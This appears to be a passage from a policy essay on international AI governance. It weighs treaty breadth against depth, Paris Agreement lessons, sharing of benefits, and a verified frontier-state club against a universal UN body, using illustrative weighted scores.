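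Restraining AI development requires some coordination between countries. If the United States measured the computing power used in training and China counted chips, neither could tell whether the other was keeping to a shared limit. But existing law can hinder enforcement. A group of countries that refused to import untested AI models from outsiders might breach the WTO's rule on equal treatment, unless an exception applied, such as the one for national security. Coordinators also want organisations to share information freely, but inspectors have to keep much of what they learn secret.

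Donors who coordinate can avoid building three training centres in one capital and none in the next. But common rules can hurt poorer countries. A safety test that costs $500,000 is trivial for Google but could use up a Kenyan start-up's whole budget. Recipients may also get better offers when donors compete for their support than when all the money comes from one fund.

Assistance makes wide coverage easier. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that more countries ratified those that offered financial or technical help. With a fixed budget, though, each new recipient leaves less for the others. The $3 billion fund that Guterres requested could give $100 million each to 30 countries, but only about $25 million each to the 118 countries that belonged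 to none of the AI initiatives in the UN advisory body's sample.

### Coverage against restraint

Covering more countries makes a ban more effective when the banned activity can easily move abroad, but reluctant countries may join only if the rules are weak. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth (how many countries an agreement binds) and depth (how much it changes what they do). All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice by early 2023. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership.

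A shallow agreement can achieve more than a deep one if enough countries join. In Barrett's earlier model, only four of 200 countries acted and the rest took a free ride. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) studies treaties that every country joins and that require only as much as they can without losing members. It finds that countries often do better this way, if one somewhat relaxes the usual assumption about how rationally they behave. The earlier example illustrates why. Full effort costs a country 10 and gives every country 3, and partial effort costs and gives proportionately less.

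| Treaty | Total effort | Each member's result | Combined result for all 200 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 countries make full effort | 4 | 2 | 2,360 |
| 200 countries make 2% of full effort | 4 | 11.8 | 2,360 |
| 200 countries make 5% of full effort | 10 | 29.5 | 5,900 |

A country would gain only 0.35 by leaving the 5 per cent treaty, whereas the fifth member of a treaty requiring full effort gained 7 by leaving. A mild response from the other members would therefore be enough to deter a country from leaving the 5 per cent treaty, but they would still have to be willing to carry it out.

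This reasoning works best where many small contributions add up, as they might in reporting AI incidents or investigating fraud. It works badly for frontier training, because most countries have no such training to give up. A small reduction by every developer might also achieve nothing if the danger begins at a certain level of capability.

Broadening an agreement's membership need not make its commitments shallower if members can accept different duties. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off between breadth and depth to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

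| Agreement | Each country's pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 60, 100 | 180 |
| The two cleaner countries accept a ceiling of 50 | 20, 50, 100 | 170 |
| All three accept a ceiling of 90 | 20, 60, 90 | 170 |
| Each country cuts its own pollution by a fifth | 16, 48, 80 | 144 |

With a single ceiling, the dirtiest country will join only if the ceiling rises to 90 tonnes, and then the middle country no longer has to cut anything. With separate limits, the dirtiest country cuts 20 tonnes and the others still make their own cuts. In Gilligan's model, excluding a reluctant country therefore gains the others nothing and loses its contribution. GATT's history fits this argument, since its founders invited countries widely and India, one of the world's most protectionist, was an early member. The trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments remains where members need a single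 policy, as with the EU's common currency.

An AI agreement could assign different duties to different countries. The United States and China could accept limits and inspections, the Netherlands and Taiwan could control exports of chips and the machines that make them, and other countries could report large data centres. But if a model above a certain level of capability is dangerous no matter who builds it, the limit on capability has to be the same for every country. A higher limit for one country would allow the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

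In 1998, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom instead recommended starting with a small, ambitious group and admitting other countries as they become willing to accept its rules. In the simplified version of their model that Gilligan presents, members vote on one policy for everyone. If eleven countries are ranked from most to least ambitious, a majority vote of all eleven will settle on the policy the sixth prefers. The five most ambitious countries, voting alone, would settle on the third's, which is much stricter. The European Economic Community began this way with six countries and later expanded.

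Research on other agreements gives this order some support. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large group has trouble reaching a deep first agreement because its members want different things, but that this trade-off should disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a coalition that starts small and can grow large.

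Starting with a small group of countries has two weaknesses for AI. First, the most willing countries may not be the ones whose participation matters. New Zealand and Norway could form a very ambitious group without slowing the AI race, so the founders would have to include the United States and China, even if they were reluctant. Second, countries may resent rules they did not help write. Roberts and colleagues note that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions for this reason and have pushed for negotiations at the UN instead.

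Bernauer and colleagues also tested which kinds of depth discouraged countries from ratifying. Specific duties, such as numerical targets, reduced the number of ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement had no clear effect. They concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members. However, their 200 treaties are all ones that governments managed to negotiate, so the data would omit any treaty that the prospect of inspections had prevented. Environmental inspections also seldom expose military secrets, whereas the risk of exposing them is a large part of what makes an AI agreement difficult to verify.

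### What the Paris Agreement gained and gave up

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments gave up much of Kyoto's depth to include nearly every country. Each member chooses its own climate target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing one. Cihon and colleagues explain that negotiators kept legal duties to a minimum so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Barrett asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* (2015) whether 195 states could agree only because the text required so little of them.

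Despite the concession, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Almost all the other members have stayed.

The climate outlook has improved since 2015, but not enough to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. At the time of the Paris conference, projected warming was 3–3.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries met their targets in full. Yet global greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024 to a record level, and fewer than a third of the members had submitted their new targets by the end of September 2025.

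It is hard to know how much of the improvement the agreement caused. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, partly because of policies that began before 2015, and too few countries stayed outside the agreement to allow a good comparison. Members also set their own targets, so a government that meets its target may only have done what it already planned. In a 2022 survey that Roberts and colleagues cite, climate experts judged the boldest pledges to be the most credible, which suggests that voluntary targets are more than empty promises. But governments with strong support for climate policy at home are probably more likely both to make bold pledges and to keep them. The agreement has most likely helped somewhat, by giving campaigners and investors a target to hold governments to.

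A stricter treaty might not have done better, since some countries stayed out of Kyoto and some emissions shifted to places it didn't limit. For AI, the more serious problem with the Paris design is that reviews are five years apart, and the technology can change a great deal in that time.

### Benefit against restraint

Sharing benefits can make restraint worthwhile, as the payment from winner to loser did for Anna and Ben. Restraint can also help spread the benefits, because if the leading developers slow down, other countries have more time to train officials and prepare their workers before the next models arrive.

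The harm from delay is easiest to see in medicine. Suppose a new model would save a million lives a year and a pause delays it by one year. If an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the pause saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 8,000. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the reduction must be more than 10 percentage points. People who value lives in the same way can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about the risk. A sceptic may also doubt that a pause would lower the risk at all, especially if a less careful rival kept going.

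Limits on frontier training conflict less with the needs of poor countries than with a country's wish for enough computing power and expertise to build frontier models itself. A clinic without a doctor can use an older model. Helping a country build frontier models would add a competitor, and the country would keep the skills even if the donor later withdrew, as with civilian nuclear assistance.

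Refusing to help preserves the present leaders' advantage, so many governments will see limits as a way of holding them back. A donor could attach safety conditions to its help, but recipients may not trust its motives. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador Jia Guide described digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. Offering chips to any country that accepts inspections is compatible with that principle, but offering them only to countries that reject Chinese models would violate it.

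Wider access to AI is also not always a benefit. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the UN for treating limited access mainly as a shortage to overcome, and ask who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. A welfare office would do better without a system that wrongly stops people's payments, so caution is also the more beneficial choice in such cases.

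### Comparing a club with a universal body

The choice between two hypothetical designs can depend on the method used to weigh the objectives. The first is a verified club, in which the United States, China and a few other frontier AI states limit large training runs and inspect one another. The second is a universal UN body that trains officials and helps countries obtain computing power but places no limits on AI. The scores, from 0 to 10, are only illustrative.

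| Objective | Verified club | Universal UN body |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 5 | 6 |
| Coverage | 3 | 9 |
| Restraint of competition | 8 | 1 |
| Collective benefit | 2 | 7 |

*Strict ranking* compares designs on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. The club wins if restraint comes first, and the UN body wins if any other objective does. This method is simple, but it can give absurd results. If restraint came first, a design that scored 8.1 on restraint and 0 on everything else would beat one that scored 8 on restraint and 10 on everything else.

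A *weighted sum* lets strength on one objective make up for weakness on another. Each objective gets a share of the total weight, and a design's result is:

result = sum of (weight × score)

The results below vary the weight on restraint and divide the rest equally among the other three objectives.

| Weight on restraint | Verified club | Universal UN body |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.50 | 5.75 |
| 36.4% | 5.03 | 5.03 |
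| 50% | 5.67 | 4.17 |

The club leads by 7 points on restraint and trails by 12 points on the other objectives combined. It scores higher overall if a point on restraint counts for more than about 1.7 points on any other objective, which means giving restraint more than about 36 per cent of the total weight.

Doubts about the scores can change the weight restraint needs for the club to score highest by more than most disagreements about values would. If cheating reduced the club's restraint score from 8 to 6, that weight would have to be more than 44 per cent. If the United States and China had only an even chance of forming the club, and failure scored 0 on everything, it would have to be about 65 per cent. Someone who cares a great deal about restraint could therefore still prefer to spend the next few years on the UN body.

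A weighted sum also assumes that enough training courses can make up for an unrestrained race. That is doubtful if the race could end in a disaster that destroys the benefits too.

*Minimum levels* avoid this by rejecting any design that scores too low on an essential objective. A minimum of 3 on all four objectives rules out both the UN body and the club. The UN body, which wins at equal weights, scores only 1 on restraint, and the club, which wins when restraint has 50 per cent of the weight, scores only 2 on benefit. The designers therefore have to improve one of them. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's might give the club the point it lacks, but the UN body could gain its two points only if the frontier states agreed to limits.

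Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and small differences in scores matter a lot near it. If the minimum is 3, a design that scores 2.9 fails, even though nobody could measure restraint that precisely.

*Sequencing* means pursuing the objectives in a deliberate order instead of choosing one design permanently. The frontier states could form the club, then add a fund and admit more members. Or the UN body could come first and build the trust and expertise that a later agreement on limits would need. In either case, the later steps may never happen. The nuclear powers, for example, promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament but have not disarmed. Countries asked to wait for their share of the benefits therefore have good reason to demand some of it at the start.

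Deadlines and reversibility can help decide which measures come first. A limit on computing power gets harder to agree on and monitor as the number of chips grows, which favours early action. Donors should start with hosted access to models, which they can withdraw, before they consider publishing weights. Training officials takes years and poses little danger, so there is no reason to delay it until a deal on restraint is reached.

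### What governments and others wanted from the UN

Before the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, the UN spent six months asking governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

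Governments may still think safety is important despite this split. The form, which OECD (2026) also completed, appears to have let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, so the top theme was probably the one that the most respondents chose. That count does not measure how much safety anyone would give up for more capacity-building, and safety covers much more than slowing a race. Most governments also have no frontier developers to restrain, but many lack trained staff, so they may have chosen what they thought the UN could help them with.

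People also chose whether to respond, so we can learn little from the submissions about what the general public in any country wants. They do represent a wider range of voices than most AI forums. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most.

Governments' speeches in Geneva showed similar differences. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all based their approach on human rights law. The one recurring theme was universal access to AI, which the paper describes as the most likely area for real commitments. If so, the UN may make progress on collective benefit well before restraint, because fewer governments object to it.

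The dialogue's co-chairs reported emerging agreement that countries need the capacity to use AI as well as access to it, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, according to a summary published by the UN's technology office (UN ODET, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, notes that they also acknowledged differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek agreement among governments on priority areas before a UN review in September 2027.

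### Who may set the weights

The result of a weighted sum can depend on who sets the weights. Suppose a third of the participants give restraint a weight of 60 per cent and the rest give it 20 per cent. The average is 33 per cent, and the UN body wins. If the participants are split equally, the average is 40 per cent and the club wins. An organiser could therefore change the result by inviting different people.

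The UN usually gives each government one vote. This protects small countries, but it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same influence as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many governments also do not answer to voters. Allocating votes by population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, which other governments would be unlikely to accept.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, argue that good results are not enough to make global governance of AI legitimate. They hold that it also needs at least minimally democratic decision-making, and conclude that much of the existing governance lacks this. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, including Erman and Furendal, distinguish in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) between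 explaining the existing rules and judging what they ought to be. The UN consultation helps explain the rules, but it could not establish that capacity-building deserves more weight than safety, even if every government chose capacity-building.

Roberts and colleagues judge a regime's legitimacy by whether it helps states and others coordinate in ways that benefit them all, and whether it makes decisions democratically. The universal UN body does well on democratic procedure, at least among governments, but could lose legitimacy if it achieved little. The club might do more to prevent a disaster, but most of the world would have no say in it.

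How much it matters that a club of countries excludes others depends on what the club does. If its members only limit and inspect one another, the main burden falls on their own companies and citizens. If they also deny chips to Brazil, they exercise power over Brazilians, who have no vote in the club. The members could give outsiders a vote on export rules while keeping inspection reports to themselves. Sharing the vote would slow some decisions but might make outsiders more willing to follow the rules.

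Formal votes do not guarantee influence. Technical committees write some of the most value-laden AI standards, and Roberts and colleagues cite evidence that civil society groups object less often to more technical proposals. Roberts and colleagues also doubt that inviting more groups would help much, because few have the money or expertise to contribute. Organisers also influence the outcome through the agenda. Participants at a meeting the Global Network Initiative held after the Geneva dialogue asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda.

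### Leaving priorities to separate forums

Governments could also avoid choosing a single set of weights, because the frontier states could join both the club and the UN body. Each forum would then pursue its own objective, and a deadlock over training limits would not delay courses for officials in Malawi. Roberts and colleagues favour this approach because cooperation can continue in one forum when politics blocks it in another. Cihon and colleagues note proposals to cover military AI with separate treaties, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons and another on legal liability, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

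Governments that use separate forums still have to weigh the objectives against each other, because they have limited money and few AI experts. A rich country that funds the club generously and the UN body poorly has favoured the club's objectives without having to defend that choice. The forums may also work against each other. For example, the UN body could help a country build a large data centre that the club's inspectors have no right to visit.

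Separate forums also make bargains harder. A government that wants computing power in return for accepting limits has to negotiate both together, which it cannot do if one forum controls the computing power and another writes the limits. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by putting its Fund and its phase-out dates in the same treaty. Separate forums are reasonable for subjects such as incident reporting and training officials, which can succeed independently, but they are less suited to setting limits that some countries will accept only in exchange for a share of the benefits.
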